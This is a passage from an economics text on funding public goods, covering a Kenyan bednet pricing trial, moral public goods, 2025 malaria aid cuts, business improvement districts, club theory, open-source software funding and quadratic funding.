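Surveyors later visited 226 women at home without warning. About 62 per cent said they were using the net, and the surveyors saw it hanging in 57 per cent of homes. Women who had paid $0.15 or $0.30 were less likely to use it than women who got it free, and women who had paid $0.60 were more likely, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The envelopes made no significant difference either. Women who paid were no more anaemic than other patients, so the charge did not direct nets to those who needed them most. Of all the women at clinics that gave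 nets away, 65 per cent were using one, compared with 15 per cent at clinics that charged $0.60.

Few women bought nets at the top price, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect of price on use. Its result for coverage is much firmer, because any extra use among buyers was far too small to make up for the women who didn't buy. Kenyans already knew about nets from years of advertising, so a price might work differently for an unfamiliar product.

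Cohen and Dupas show how these results bear on the right subsidy. If $k$ is the benefit to other people of one more hanging net, $H$ the number of nets that people hang and $N$ the number they leave in the packet or use for something else, the efficient subsidy per net is

$$T = k \cdot \frac{dH/dT}{d(H+N)/dT}.$$

The subsidy for a net should equal the benefit to others when someone hangs it, multiplied by the fraction of the extra nets that people hang when the subsidy rises. Comparing free nets with nets at $0.60, the researchers estimated this fraction at 0.95, though it could plausibly be as low as 0.58. The charge therefore seems to have mostly deterred women who would have used the net.

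The benefit to others can be large. In an earlier Kenyan trial, people living within 300 metres of villages that received nets gained as much protection as the villagers did. By one estimate, at least half of a community must use nets before the wider benefits become strong, and Cohen and Dupas knew of no programme that charged for nets and reached that level. A family that goes without a net because of the price therefore leaves its neighbours less protected too, whereas turning people away at the village gate harmed only those who stayed out.

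The demand for nets also weakens Minasian's case for prices as a source of information. Nets are very valuable to a pregnant woman in western Kenya, so the researchers suspected that many women couldn't afford them. If so, whether a woman bought a net at a given price depended on how much cash she had, and was little evidence of what the net was worth to her. According to *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, this and similar studies helped shift policy towards lower fees for preventive health products.

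### Why patents attract little research on diseases of the poor

A patent holder earns what customers pay, however many lives the invention saves. Suppose two drugs would each cost $500 million to develop. One would treat a million people in rich countries who would pay $1,000 each, bringing in $1 billion. The other would treat 200 million people in poor countries who could pay only $1 each, bringing in $200 million. A company would develop only the first, even if the second would save far more lives.

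Kremer's patent buyout wouldn't solve this. Bidders at an auction would offer at most $200 million for the second patent, and a markup that doubled the bid would bring the price to $400 million, still less than the drug cost to develop. Diseases of the poor would need a much larger markup, because the gap between what an invention is worth and what its owner can collect is much wider.

Governments and foundations can pay for the research directly, or promise to buy a vaccine at a set price if somebody invents one. But any country can use the resulting knowledge, so each government has a reason to let others pay.

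### Moral public goods

Many people in rich countries who will never meet anyone with malaria would be glad if fewer people died of it. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), the economist Milton Friedman was the first to point out that such concern creates a free-rider problem. In a passage the paper quotes from *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman wrote that he was "distressed by the sight of poverty" and benefited equally whoever paid to relieve it. People might each be willing to contribute only if everyone else did. Friedman thought public pressure could solve the problem in small communities but would be less effective in large, impersonal ones.

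The economists Harold Hochman and James Rodgers argued in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969) that when rich people care about how the poor are doing, some transfers from rich to poor leave both better off.

In his 2020 essay *Moral public goods*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano describes a hypothetical kingdom with a million peasants and 1,000 nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself or herself as about all the peasants combined. Well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra coin adds 10,000 times as much to a peasant's well-being as to a noble's.

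If a peasant earns 1 coin and a noble earns 10,000, one more coin raises the peasant's well-being by about 1 and the noble's by 1/10,000. But nobles care a millionth as much about any one peasant as about themselves, so they count the peasant's gain as only 1/1,000,000. They therefore value keeping the coin 100 times as much as giving it away, and no noble gives anything.

A tax changes the comparison. If every noble pays one coin, each loses 1/10,000 as before, but the peasants get 1,000 coins, which each noble values at 1/1,000. The benefit is ten times the cost, so every noble favours the tax. If the tax takes a share $t$ of nobles' incomes and divides the money equally among the peasants, each noble's gain compared with no tax is

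$$\ln(1-t) + \ln(1+10t).$$

This is largest at $t = 0.45$, where the nobles and the peasants have equal total incomes. On these numbers, a 90 per cent tax leaves a noble about as well off as no tax at all, though Christiano writes that the nobles prefer that rate.

Unlike most taxes, this one would pass Wicksell's test of near-unanimous consent. The nobles all want what it would achieve, but it would still have to be compulsory, because any noble who could escape it would. At 45 per cent, an exempt noble would keep 4,500 more coins, while each peasant would lose less than a hundredth of a coin.

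Christiano was arguing against David Friedman, whose book *The Machinery of Freedom* holds that gifts can help the poor just as well as taxes can. David Friedman reasoned that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, a kind person will do it without a politician. If almost nobody does, a kind person still might, but a politician won't. The kingdom is a counterexample to his first claim, because every noble wants the peasants helped but none helps them.

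Several readers of Christiano's essay doubted that real people resemble the nobles. One pointed out that generosity is uneven, so the most generous quarter of a population might relieve hunger through voluntary societies. In the kingdom, a noble would have to care 100 times more about the peasants before he would give on his own. Christiano replied that people must care far more to give than to vote for a tax. The ratio is 1,000 in the kingdom, the number of nobles, and can exceed a million in a modern country. Still, the charities in earlier sections raised substantial sums, so some people must be well above the threshold for giving, or be giving for other reasons.

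The result also depends on how nobles feel about one another, because a noble who sympathises with other taxpayers counts their losses too. In another calculation from the discussion, the best tax is about 27 per cent if each noble cares equally about himself or herself, the nobles as a group and the peasants as a group. It is zero if each cares ten times as much about the nobles as about the peasants.

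The hardest objection to Christiano's argument concerns foreign aid. He suggested that if people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might send 10 per cent of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50 per cent. A reader asked why, then, governments had put so much more effort into treaties on other shared problems, such as damage to the ozone layer. Rich countries have a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income, but nobody enforces it. The argument also implies that large countries should give a bigger share, because their taxpayers make up more of the world's donors. But in the figures the reader cited, the most generous countries were the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden, which all have small populations.

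The reader concluded that governments give aid partly for prestige, which a binding treaty would take away. Christiano answered that countries rarely coordinate well on anything, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence for this, but he agreed that Americans don't want to spend much on aid. His example shows that a tax for the poor can benefit the people who pay it, but not how many taxpayers care enough for this to be true of actual aid budgets.

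### Forethought's model of shared goods

Forethought, a research organisation, applied the same idea to a distant future in which superintelligent AI has made people extremely rich. In its model, 10 billion people share $100 trillion. They can spend it on their own basic needs ($x$), on computer simulations of themselves ($y$), or on something that everyone values, such as new and flourishing civilisations ($g$). Each person's well-being is

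$$u = \sqrt{x} + 0.025\,y + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g.$$

Each extra dollar of basics is worth less to a person than the one before, while the value of an extra dollar of simulations or of the shared good stays constant. People value a dollar of their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, and they don't care about anyone else's basics or simulations.

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Simulations of oneself | Shared good |
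|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A single owner never buys the shared good, because a dollar of simulations is always worth more to them. Uncoordinated people each make the same comparison and don't buy it either. If everyone agrees to match one another's spending, each person's dollar brings 10 billion dollars to the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to each person, twice the value of a dollar of simulations, so they spend nothing on simulations. Forethought infers that shared goods do best when power is spread widely and people can act together.

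These results depend heavily on the assumed preferences. Suppose instead that each person wants exactly one unit for personal use, and that 100 units belong either to one person or to ten. A single owner keeps one unit and can spend 99 on the shared good. Ten owners keep one unit each and spend 90 if they value the shared good too weakly to give up their own unit even when everyone acts together. Coordination also can't help if people have no values in common, and it is unnecessary if their values are all the same.

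The exception most relevant to malaria is a person who always gives a fixed share of income. Forethought thinks people today behave roughly like this, because they rarely give a much larger share after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had believed. If so, an agreement that multiplied the good each dollar does wouldn't increase what they gave.

Forethought initially hoped that people could fund shared goods through voluntary contracts. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others do, like the villagers' pledges for their lamps. If the contract needs everyone's signature, one refusal ends it, even a mistaken one. If it needs signatures from only 90 per cent of people, each person is tempted to hold out and let the others reach the threshold.

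The temptation to hold out is strong even when everyone would gain from the contract. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar of the shared good at one cent, and the contract takes effect when 900 of them agree to pay $1. Everyone would then get a benefit worth $9, but in Forethought's calculation the contract has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding. With 100 million people who each value a dollar of the good at a thousandth of a cent, the benefit rises to $900 each for a payment of $1, but the chance of success falls to 0.001 per cent. The contract becomes nearly certain only when the benefit is around $90,000 for each dollar paid. Promising signers a small payment if the contract fails hardly helps, because people hold out in the hope that it will succeed without them.

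If people could one day edit their own minds, they might stop caring about the shared good to avoid being asked to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours governments with the power to tax, although it accepts that some people would pay for things they don't value. It also warns against a world of many independent powers that can't compel one another to contribute. Foreign aid already depends on such powers, though there are far fewer of them.

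### Malaria funding after the 2025 cuts

The United States and other Western countries cut their development aid in 2025. *Malaria Progress Stalls As Mosquitoes Evolve And Funding Falls* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that worldwide malaria funding fell by 10.8 per cent, from $3.98 billion in 2024 to $3.55 billion, citing WHO's *World Malaria Report 2026*. The reduced total is back at its 2015 level and covers 38 per cent of what WHO thinks malaria control needs.

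The US government gave $1.2 billion in 2025, down from $1.45 billion, according to ABC News' *Malaria cases and deaths rose in 2025 as funding gaps persisted* (2026). This cut of about $250 million was part of a fall of about $430 million in total funding. All other funders together, including the governments of affected countries, which pay the largest share, therefore spent roughly $180 million less than the year before, though some of them may have raised their contributions.

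On balance, other funders did not replace the American money in the first year. The simplest theory of crowding out predicts that other funders give more when one large donor gives less, as listeners did for American public radio. One reason may be that other rich countries were cutting their aid budgets for their own reasons. Another may be that the malaria cut was much less visible to voters than a fight over a radio station they listened to every day.

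WHO estimates that malaria funding falls almost $6 billion a year short of what is needed (Santhosh, 2026, *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says*). Spread over the billion or more people in rich countries, that is about $5 each. A person who gives $5 alone closes about a billionth of the gap, which is the same problem Christiano's nobles face.

The effect of the cuts on health is much less certain than their size. WHO estimates that malaria deaths rose by about 6,000, or 1 per cent, in 2025, and that cases rose by 9 million, to 287 million. These figures come from models rather than counts, and a 1 per cent change is small for such an estimate. WHO also blames conflict, extreme weather and resistance to drugs and insecticides, and its totals don't separate the effect of lost funding from these causes. Its claim that malaria control has prevented 15 million deaths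 since 2000 is even less direct, because it compares the actual world with a hypothetical one without these programmes.

Some effects of the cuts are easier to observe. Countries are short of key supplies, and Santhosh quotes a WHO official as saying that most countries are vaccinating on a smaller scale than planned, largely for lack of money. The smaller scale probably means more children die, because pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi found that one vaccine cut deaths from all causes by 13 per cent among children old enough to receive it.

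Malawi's malaria programme recorded about 1.8 million cases in the first half of 2026, down from 2.4 million a year earlier, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). Across southern Africa, however, cases have risen over the past two years, and allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) lists climate change and funding cuts as threats. Reported cases depend on how many sick people reach a clinic and get tested, so a shortage of tests could make a country look healthier than it is.

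The head of Malawi's programme partly credited the nets it had distributed in 2024 and 2025. Nets like those in the Kenyan trial work for about three to five years, so families may still be sleeping under ones that donors bought before the cuts. If countries can't afford to replace them, much of the harm would appear only in later years.

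## Business improvement districts: property owners who vote to tax themselves

In a business improvement district, the owners of commercial property in a small area, or sometimes the firms that trade there, vote on a levy for extra cleaning, guards, lighting or marketing. If the vote passes, all of them must pay, including those who voted against it, because the city lends the district its power to tax. The United States had about 400 of these districts in 1999 and roughly 1,000 in 2010, according to *Public Safety through Private Action* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011).

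The levy prevents free riding, since a street patrol protects every shop whether or not its owner has paid.

### How a district forms

In California, the organisers of a district draw its boundary, write a budget and work out what each property would pay, usually based on building size, plot size and the length of its street front. A 1994 law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Streets and Highways Code* (2025), then requires them to collect signatures from owners who would pay more than half of the total. The city posts a ballot to every owner and holds a public hearing at least 45 days later. The California Constitution weights each ballot by what the property would pay, and bars the levy if the weighted votes against it exceed those in favour. If it passes, the city collects the money and hands it to a non-profit company that provides the services. In Los Angeles, the owners must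 vote again after three to five years.

A district's levy is compulsory, like a tax, but a much smaller group has to consent to it, and that consent expires. The constitution also limits each property's payment to its share of the benefits beyond those the general public gets. This resembles Lindahl taxes, and if the engineer who estimates the shares got them exactly right, no owner would have a reason to vote against a district worth its cost. But while the engineer can measure a shop's street frontage, he or she has to guess how much guards are worth to the shopkeeper.

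Suppose guards would cost $200,000 a year. Three large owners would pay $40,000 each, and forty small shops would pay $2,000 each. The guards are worth $60,000 to each large owner but only $1,000 to each shop, because the shops trade mostly by day. With one vote per owner, the plan would lose by 40 to 3. With ballots weighted by payment, the three large owners have 60 per cent of the vote and win. They gain $60,000 in total and the shops lose $40,000, for a net gain of $20,000 across the district.

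Weighting fixes part of the problem with the village's vote by giving more say to people with more at stake. But the weights depend on what owners pay, and an owner who pays a lot may not gain a lot. If the guards were worth only $50,000 to each of the three large owners, those owners would gain $30,000 in total after paying the levy and the shops would still lose $40,000, but the levy would pass by the same margin.

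Californian law limits the influence of a single dominant owner at the petition stage by ignoring any part of one owner's share above 40 per cent. The limit does not affect three owners with 20 per cent each, and the constitution's rule for the ballot has no such limit. In 2001 Berkeley made districts easier to start by lowering the petition threshold from 50 to 30 per cent, and let them run for ten years instead of five, according to the Berkeley Municipal Code's *7.94.010 Purpose*.

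### Crime in Los Angeles

Los Angeles had no districts before the 1994 law and later had 30, which made it a good place to study them. Some spend a lot for their size. The Hollywood Entertainment District, for example, spent about $1.4 million per square kilometre on security, slightly more than the city's police spent there.

The economist Leah Brooks (2006), in *Volunteering to Be Taxed*, used police records from 1990 to 2002 for 1,009 small areas, 124 of which contained at least part of a district. She compared each area before and after a district formed, allowing for trends in the surrounding part of the city, and found that a district was associated with 51 fewer crimes a year, a fall of 9 per cent.

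That comparison could mislead, because owners might form a district when a neighbourhood is already improving, or when it is getting desperate. Brooks therefore looked for neighbourhoods that had come close to forming one. Only one neighbourhood had voted a district down, because organisers usually drop a plan that looks likely to lose. But the city helped to pay for consultants if owners could show enough support, which left a record of serious attempts. She found 26 neighbourhoods that had come close, including six that formed districts just after her data ended. Compared with them, areas with districts had 42 fewer crimes a year, a fall of 7 per cent.

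This is a much better comparison than one with the rest of the city, because owners in both groups wanted a district enough to start organising one. The owners who succeeded may still have been better organised in other ways, such as getting the police to respond. Matching districts with areas of similar crime history gave a fall of 5 per cent, and matching them with their neighbours gave a fall of about 7 per cent. The version published in 2008 put the range at 6 to 10 per cent.

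Brooks estimated that districts spent roughly $3,000 for each crime avoided. About one in seven of the avoided crimes was violent. Counting only those, the cost was about $21,000 each, while a serious assault, the least costly violent crime in her comparison, costs society about $57,000. She also thought districts compared well with the police, who spend $20,000 to $86,000 to prevent a violent crime by national estimates. That claim is weaker, because a similar calculation from Los Angeles police figures gave only $8,000 to $34,000.

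Cook and MacDonald studied the same 30 districts using data from 1994 to 2005. They found 28 fewer serious crimes a year in each affected neighbourhood, a fall of 11 per cent, with the largest fall in robberies. Crime had been slightly lower than usual in the two years before a district started, so the fall wasn't a return to normal after a bad spell. Each extra $10,000 a year spent on security in a neighbourhood was associated with 3.37 fewer crimes, again about $3,000 a crime. The nine districts that spent nothing on security had no significant fall in total crime.

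Cook and MacDonald put the social benefit of the guards at about 20 times the spending on them. This estimate depends heavily on the cost of a robbery, which they took to be around $260,000, based on what people say they would pay to reduce the risk or on what juries award. If only the direct costs of victims' injuries count, their figures still imply a benefit of about three times the spending.

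A district that only moved crime to nearby streets would not make the city as a whole safer. If the Los Angeles districts were doing this, their crime should have fallen much more relative to neighbouring areas than relative to the rest of the city, but Brooks found that it hadn't. Cook and MacDonald looked at 243 neighbouring areas and found about four fewer crimes a year in each, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

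The margin of error is wide, though, running from about 21 fewer crimes to 12 more in each neighbouring area. At the upper end, displacement would cancel about 60 per cent of the districts' gains. The evidence makes large-scale displacement unlikely but does not rule out a moderate amount.

### People without a vote

Tenants can vote only if they are directly liable for the levy. Shopkeepers whose landlords pass the cost on through the rent cannot vote, nor can residents who own no property in the district. Tenants may also gain less than owners do. Brooks notes that when a neighbourhood improves too much, rising rents drive merchants out. Ten of the Los Angeles districts charged merchants instead of property owners, and these ten accounted for only a tenth of all the districts' spending. Crime fell by about 12 per cent in the districts that charged property owners and by an insignificant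 3 per cent in those that charged merchants.

The most serious complaint is about how the districts treat homeless people. For *Homeless Exclusion Districts*, a report from a Berkeley law clinic, Epstein, Lim and colleagues (2018) surveyed Californian districts and studied eleven closely. Almost half of the districts that responded listed lobbying among their main expenses. Several had campaigned for laws against sitting, sleeping or begging in public, or against state bills that would have protected people who do so.

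In San Francisco's Union Square, the district's staff were told to stand about 15 feet from people begging lawfully and ask passers-by not to give. In Los Angeles, four residents of Skid Row sued a district and the city for taking homeless people's belongings without notice, and won a settlement that restricted the practice. Of 72 homeless people interviewed inside districts, 62 said the police had approached them, and a third said district employees had asked them to leave.

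The clinic wrote the report for a homeless people's advocacy group and interviewed nobody outside the districts, so the figures don't show that police approach people more often inside them. The clinic also found that the surveyed cities passed 61 laws of this kind in the twenty years before 1995 and 193 in the next twenty, while districts multiplied, but it concedes that this doesn't prove the districts caused the laws.

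Districts reply that they help homeless people. The downtown Berkeley district counted 2,166 referrals to shelters and other services in a year, and the one in downtown Sacramento said its outreach team had helped to house 84 people in 2016. A Sacramento district official opposed a bill to give people the right to rest in public, arguing that living on the streets shortens lives and that the bill would make it harder to get people off them. But only 18 per cent of the homeless people in the survey said a district had referred them anywhere, and most of those did not find the referral helpful.

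The crime studies can't settle this dispute because they count reported crimes, and the fall in arrests that Cook and MacDonald found covers only serious offences. If a guard wakes a man in a doorway and moves him on, the data don't record it. Brooks treats dealing with "the presence of transients" as a benefit that her figures miss, while Epstein and colleagues see it as the main harm. A full account would need to estimate how much being moved on harms people, and neither evaluation includes such an estimate.

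Private owners who vote for a levy tax the public as well as themselves, because the levy also applies to publicly owned buildings. In the eleven districts, these buildings supplied 17 per cent of the levy on average, and 52 per cent in San Francisco's Civic Center. Taxpayers therefore help pay for services, and sometimes lobbying, that private owners have chosen.

### Choosing a town by moving

Zambrano and Holder (2018) explain in *Public Economies and the Endogenous Choice of Institutions* that Elinor Ostrom counted neighbourhood associations, clubs and special districts among the many institutions that solve problems of this kind but are neither purely market nor purely state. The two main economic theories of how such groups form are that people move between places and that they join clubs.

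Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) was a reply to Samuelson's point that people have reason to understate how much they want a public good. A family that chooses a suburb for its schools reveals what it wants by moving there. Tiebout's model makes seven assumptions.

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Households can move freely | Badly, since moving is expensive |
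| They know what each town offers and charges | Partly |
| There are many towns to choose from | Well around big cities, badly elsewhere |
| Jobs don't limit where people live | Badly, except for people who live on investments or pensions |
| One town's services don't affect another | Badly for policing and disease control |
| Each town has a best size, because something is in fixed supply | Quite well |
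| Towns below their best size attract people, and towns above it shed them | Only the first half |

Tiebout uses a beach as his example of a fixed supply. If 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach and the town has 600, the town can't double its population and still give people the beach they came for. He knew his assumptions were extreme. He also remarked that no sensible politician would admit a city was too big. Where towns affect one another, he thought a larger government should take over some services.

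The assumption about knowledge may matter less than it seems. Shops compete for all their customers even if only a few compare prices, and *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* used a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a minority of well-informed movers could make towns compete in the same way.

*The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's 'A Pure Theory of Local Public Expenditures'* argues that James Buchanan, by contrast, saw moving as a source of waste. Moving can be wasteful partly because households don't consider the higher tax bills of those who stay behind or the crowding they cause where they arrive.

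A business improvement district gives property owners some of the choice over local services that people can otherwise get by moving. Owners can't move their land to a cleaner street, so they pay to clean the street they have.

### How many members a club should have

Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) concerns goods between private and public, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded, so a club should grow until the added crowding outweighs the saving.

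Suppose a pool costs $10,000 a year to run. Each member would pay $500 for an empty pool, and $4 less for every member in the club. With $n$ members sharing the cost equally, each one's net gain is

$$500 - 4n - \frac{10{,}000}{n}.$$

| Members | Each one's share of the cost | Loss from crowding | Net gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $400 | $100 | $0 |
| 40 | $250 | $160 | $90 |
| 50 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
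| 80 | $125 | $320 | $55 |
| 100 | $100 | $400 | $0 |

Members are best off in a club of 50 people. If crowding cost $1 per member instead of $4, the best size would be 100. If it cost nothing, the club should admit everyone, which is why Samuelson objected to charging for television.

The club size that is best for members isn't always best for everyone. Suppose 62 people in the town want to swim. A club of 50 gains $5,000 in total and leaves out 12 people, too few to run a pool of their own. Admitting them would raise the total gain to about $5,600 but cut each existing member's gain from $100 to $91, so the members would vote against it. The problem shrinks if there are enough people to form several full clubs, which is also why Tiebout's model needs many towns.

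Homeowners' associations combine features of a club and a town. A developer writes the duty to pay dues and follow shared rules into the deeds before selling the first house, so everyone who buys has accepted it. This avoids the holdouts that make unanimous agreement hard to reach, because the developer is the only owner at that point. Owners usually vote on later decisions, however, and anyone who dislikes the result has to sell their house to escape it.

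### Exit and its price

The chance to leave can protect people from a local majority. Suppose the forty households in the lopsided village that had to pay for lamps they didn't want could move to a village without lamps, at a cost equivalent to 5 a year. All forty would leave, and the remaining sixty would each have to pay 13.33 for lamps worth 12 to them, so they would do better to drop the plan. If the lamps were worth 20 to each of the sixty, they would keep them. But if moving cost 10 a year, the forty would stay and pay.

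A majority that wants the minority gone has no reason to care about the minority's threat to leave. Hundreds of Black children left Prince Edward County for schools elsewhere, which put no pressure on the supervisors. Similarly, when a guard moves a homeless person on, the owners who pay the guard count it as success.

A homeowner who sells after a town adopts a wasteful tax still bears much of the loss, because buyers will owe the tax too and so pay less for the house. This is a reasonable argument for giving property owners the vote in a business district, but a weaker one for denying it to tenants, since a shop that moves loses its regular customers.

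Economists who favour Tiebout's view expect competition to drive out wasteful governments much as it drives out wasteful firms. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* compares this with the theorem that competitive markets are efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but an efficient result can still be very unequal.

Suppose a town has 100 households, half with homes worth $600,000 and half with homes worth $200,000. A 1 per cent property tax raises an average of $4,000 per household for schools and other services. If the richer half form their own town, the same rate raises $6,000 per household there and only $2,000 in the town they left. To raise $4,000 per household, the poorer town would need a rate of 2 per cent and the richer town 0.67 per cent.

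The poorer households would then want to follow, because a small house in the rich town would get them $6,000 of services for $2,000 of tax. The rich town can prevent this by banning small houses and flats. Tiebout mentions zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors" as ways for a town to stay at its best size. In the United States in 1956, such agreements often kept out Black buyers regardless of how much they could pay.

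Taxing a wider area makes it harder for rich households to separate themselves from everyone else, and California partly achieved this when the state took control of school revenue. But a family that dislikes how the state spends the money then has to leave California, whereas before it could have moved to the next town.

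## Open-source software and quadratic funding

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use, change and share for free. It is close to a pure public good, because a copy costs almost nothing and the developers give up the right to exclude anybody when they license it. Anyone who dislikes how a project is run can copy the code and carry on separately, whereas people who dislike how their town is run may have to sell a house to get away.

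In 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that writing the most widely used open-source code once would cost about $4 billion, and that the total would be $8.8 trillion if every firm had to write the code it uses for itself. The larger figure exaggerates the code's value, since firms would buy a shared substitute long before spending that much, but the benefit is clearly still far greater than the cost.

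### Who pays for free software

Much of the work on open-source software is unpaid. Maintainers review changes, fix faults and publish new versions. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that sells support for open-source code, 60 per cent of maintainers said they earned nothing from this work. Some do it because they want the program for themselves, and others because they enjoy the work or the reputation it brings.

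Donors pay for some of the rest. The free mapping program QGIS used money from donors and sponsors to fund nine improvements this year (QGIS 2026). But donations can run short. The Python Software Foundation, the charity behind the Python programming language, paused its grants program because it had reached its yearly limit early (*The PSF has paused our Grants Program*, 2025).

Firms also assign employees to projects they depend on. As Mancur Olson would predict, a firm does this when its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. This is often true of adding a feature the firm needs, but rarely of checking old code for faults.

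OpenSSL encrypts traffic for a large part of the web, but for years the technology companies that relied on it paid almost nothing to support it. The project had one full-time worker and received about $2,000 a year in donations. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of perhaps half a million secure websites. About a dozen technology companies then pledged at least $100,000 a year each, for three years, to support software of this kind, though more money might not have caught this particular fault.

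Germany funds open-source software through taxes. Its Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a government fund in 2022, had put more than €23 million, or roughly 28 cents per German resident, into about 60 projects by late 2024. GNOME, a desktop system, received €1 million of this. Because officials choose the projects, they can fund dull but important maintenance work. But users in other countries benefit without paying, and their governments do not have to contribute. State money can also come with conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant because the terms would have barred diversity programmes.

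Some firms have tried exclusion. In August 2023 HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computers, so that competitors could no longer build rival products on new versions. The old versions stayed free, and by late September other companies had used them to start a copy called OpenTofu. Redis, a widely used database, made a similar change in March 2024. About a week later, Amazon, Google and Oracle backed a copy called Valkey, and in May 2025 Redis offered an open-source licence again. A copy is an effective threat when large companies will pay programmers to maintain it. But HashiCorp kept its restrictive licence despite OpenTofu, and sold itself to IBM for $6.4 billion.

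AI coding tools have made it harder to earn money from free software by selling something alongside it. Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages, earned its income from paid templates that people discovered while reading its documentation. Programmers now ask AI models how to use the toolkit instead, so they don't see the templates. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, said that the toolkit was more popular than ever, but that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue had fallen nearly 80 per cent. The company had laid off three of its four engineers.

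AI tools can also add to maintainers' work. The curl project, whose code transfers data for billions of devices, had paid more than $100,000 since 2019 to people who reported security faults. It ended the payments in January 2026, after worthless reports, many of them written by AI, had cut the share of genuine ones from over 15 per cent to under 5 per cent. Yet in autumn 2025 a researcher using AI tools had sent curl a list that led to dozens of real fixes. The payments seem to have been part of the problem, because a plausible report had come to take almost no effort to write but still took a maintainer's time to check. Tailwind and curl are only two projects, and income losses like Tailwind's should mainly affect projects that sell to their readers.

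### The quadratic formula

Buterin and colleagues designed quadratic funding for a sponsor who has money for public goods but doesn't know which ones deserve it. Donors give to the projects they like, and if donor $i$ gives $c_i$, the project receives

$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2.$$

Under quadratic funding, a hundred gifts of 1 bring a project 10,000, while one gift of 100 brings it 100. The square expands to the gifts themselves plus $2\sqrt{c_i c_j}$ for every pair of donors. The sponsor pays the pair terms, so it rewards agreement between people and adds nothing to a lone donor's gift. If a group splits into two equal halves with separate projects, each project gets a quarter of what the single project received.

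To see how much people will give, let $S$ be the sum of the square roots, so that $F = S^2$. If donor $i$ adds one small unit to a gift of $c_i$, the project's funding rises by $S/\sqrt{c_i}$ units. A selfish donor keeps giving until that increase is worth exactly what it costs:

$$V_i'(F) \cdot \frac{S}{\sqrt{c_i}} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad V_i'(F) = \frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{S}.$$

Adding this up over all donors gives $\sum_i V_i'(F) = 1$, because the square roots on the right add up to $S$. This is the Samuelson condition for the efficient level of funding. If the square root of a donor's contribution is a hundredth of $S$, each extra unit they give raises total funding by a hundred units, which exactly offsets their incentive to ignore the 99% of the benefit that goes to others.

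In the first village, with thirty keen households and seventy lukewarm ones, each keen household would give 0.36 and each lukewarm one 0.01. The lamps would get $(30 \times 0.6 + 70 \times 0.1)^2 = 625$, which is the efficient amount, and nobody would have to measure what the lamps were worth to anyone. In the lopsided village the formula gives 324, which is also the efficient amount.

The proof assumes that each donor is a single person whom the organisers can identify, who cares only about his or her own benefit and acts alone. Donors must have a fair idea of what others are giving, so that they can adjust their own gifts. Each project's value must not depend on which other projects get funded, and must rise smoothly, with diminishing returns, as its funding grows, which rules out a bridge that is useless when half built. Money must count equally whoever holds it, so the result is fair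 only if wealth is already fairly distributed. Donors must also ignore the cost of the match.

### The bill for the match

In the example of the hundred gifts of 1, somebody else has to supply the other 9,900. In the first village, households would give only 11.50 in total, and a sponsor would have to pay the remaining 613.50, or 98 per cent of the bill.

If the village raised this with an equal tax, each household would owe 6.14. The seventy lukewarm households value these lamps at 5, so they would each lose just over 1. The majority who voted against the path could then make the same complaint again, because quadratic funding determines how much to spend but not who should pay.

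Donors who notice that their gifts raise everyone's tax will also give less. If each household took into account its own hundredth of the bill, the seventy would stop giving and spending would fall to about 195. Buterin and colleagues expect this problem to be small when a project benefits only a fraction of the people taxed, and to disappear when an outside philanthropist pays.

A philanthropist with a limited budget can scale the match down. The project then gets a fraction $\alpha$ of the quadratic amount, plus $1-\alpha$ of the plain sum of the gifts. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the village would spend only about 9 on lamps, since households also give less when the match is smaller. This is still far more than the 0.36 that selfish giving would produce.

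Buterin and colleagues suggest taxes on land and other things in fixed supply as a permanent source of money. If a town improves its schools, families bid up the price of living there. When everyone can move freely and values the schools equally, land prices rise by as much as the improvement is worth, so a tax on that rise would pay for any improvement worth making. Like Tiebout's argument, this one depends on people being able to move, and it works less well for software because its users live everywhere.

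### Fake donors and friendly ones

One person who gives 1 from each of a hundred accounts also collects 10,000. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. It can still be profitable when the match is scaled down. Buterin and colleagues calculate that at $\alpha = 0.1$ a cheat needs more than ten accounts to make a profit, but they leave out the part of the formula that returns the gifts themselves. With that part included, two accounts that give 1 each to their owner's project bring in 2.20, a profit of 0.20.

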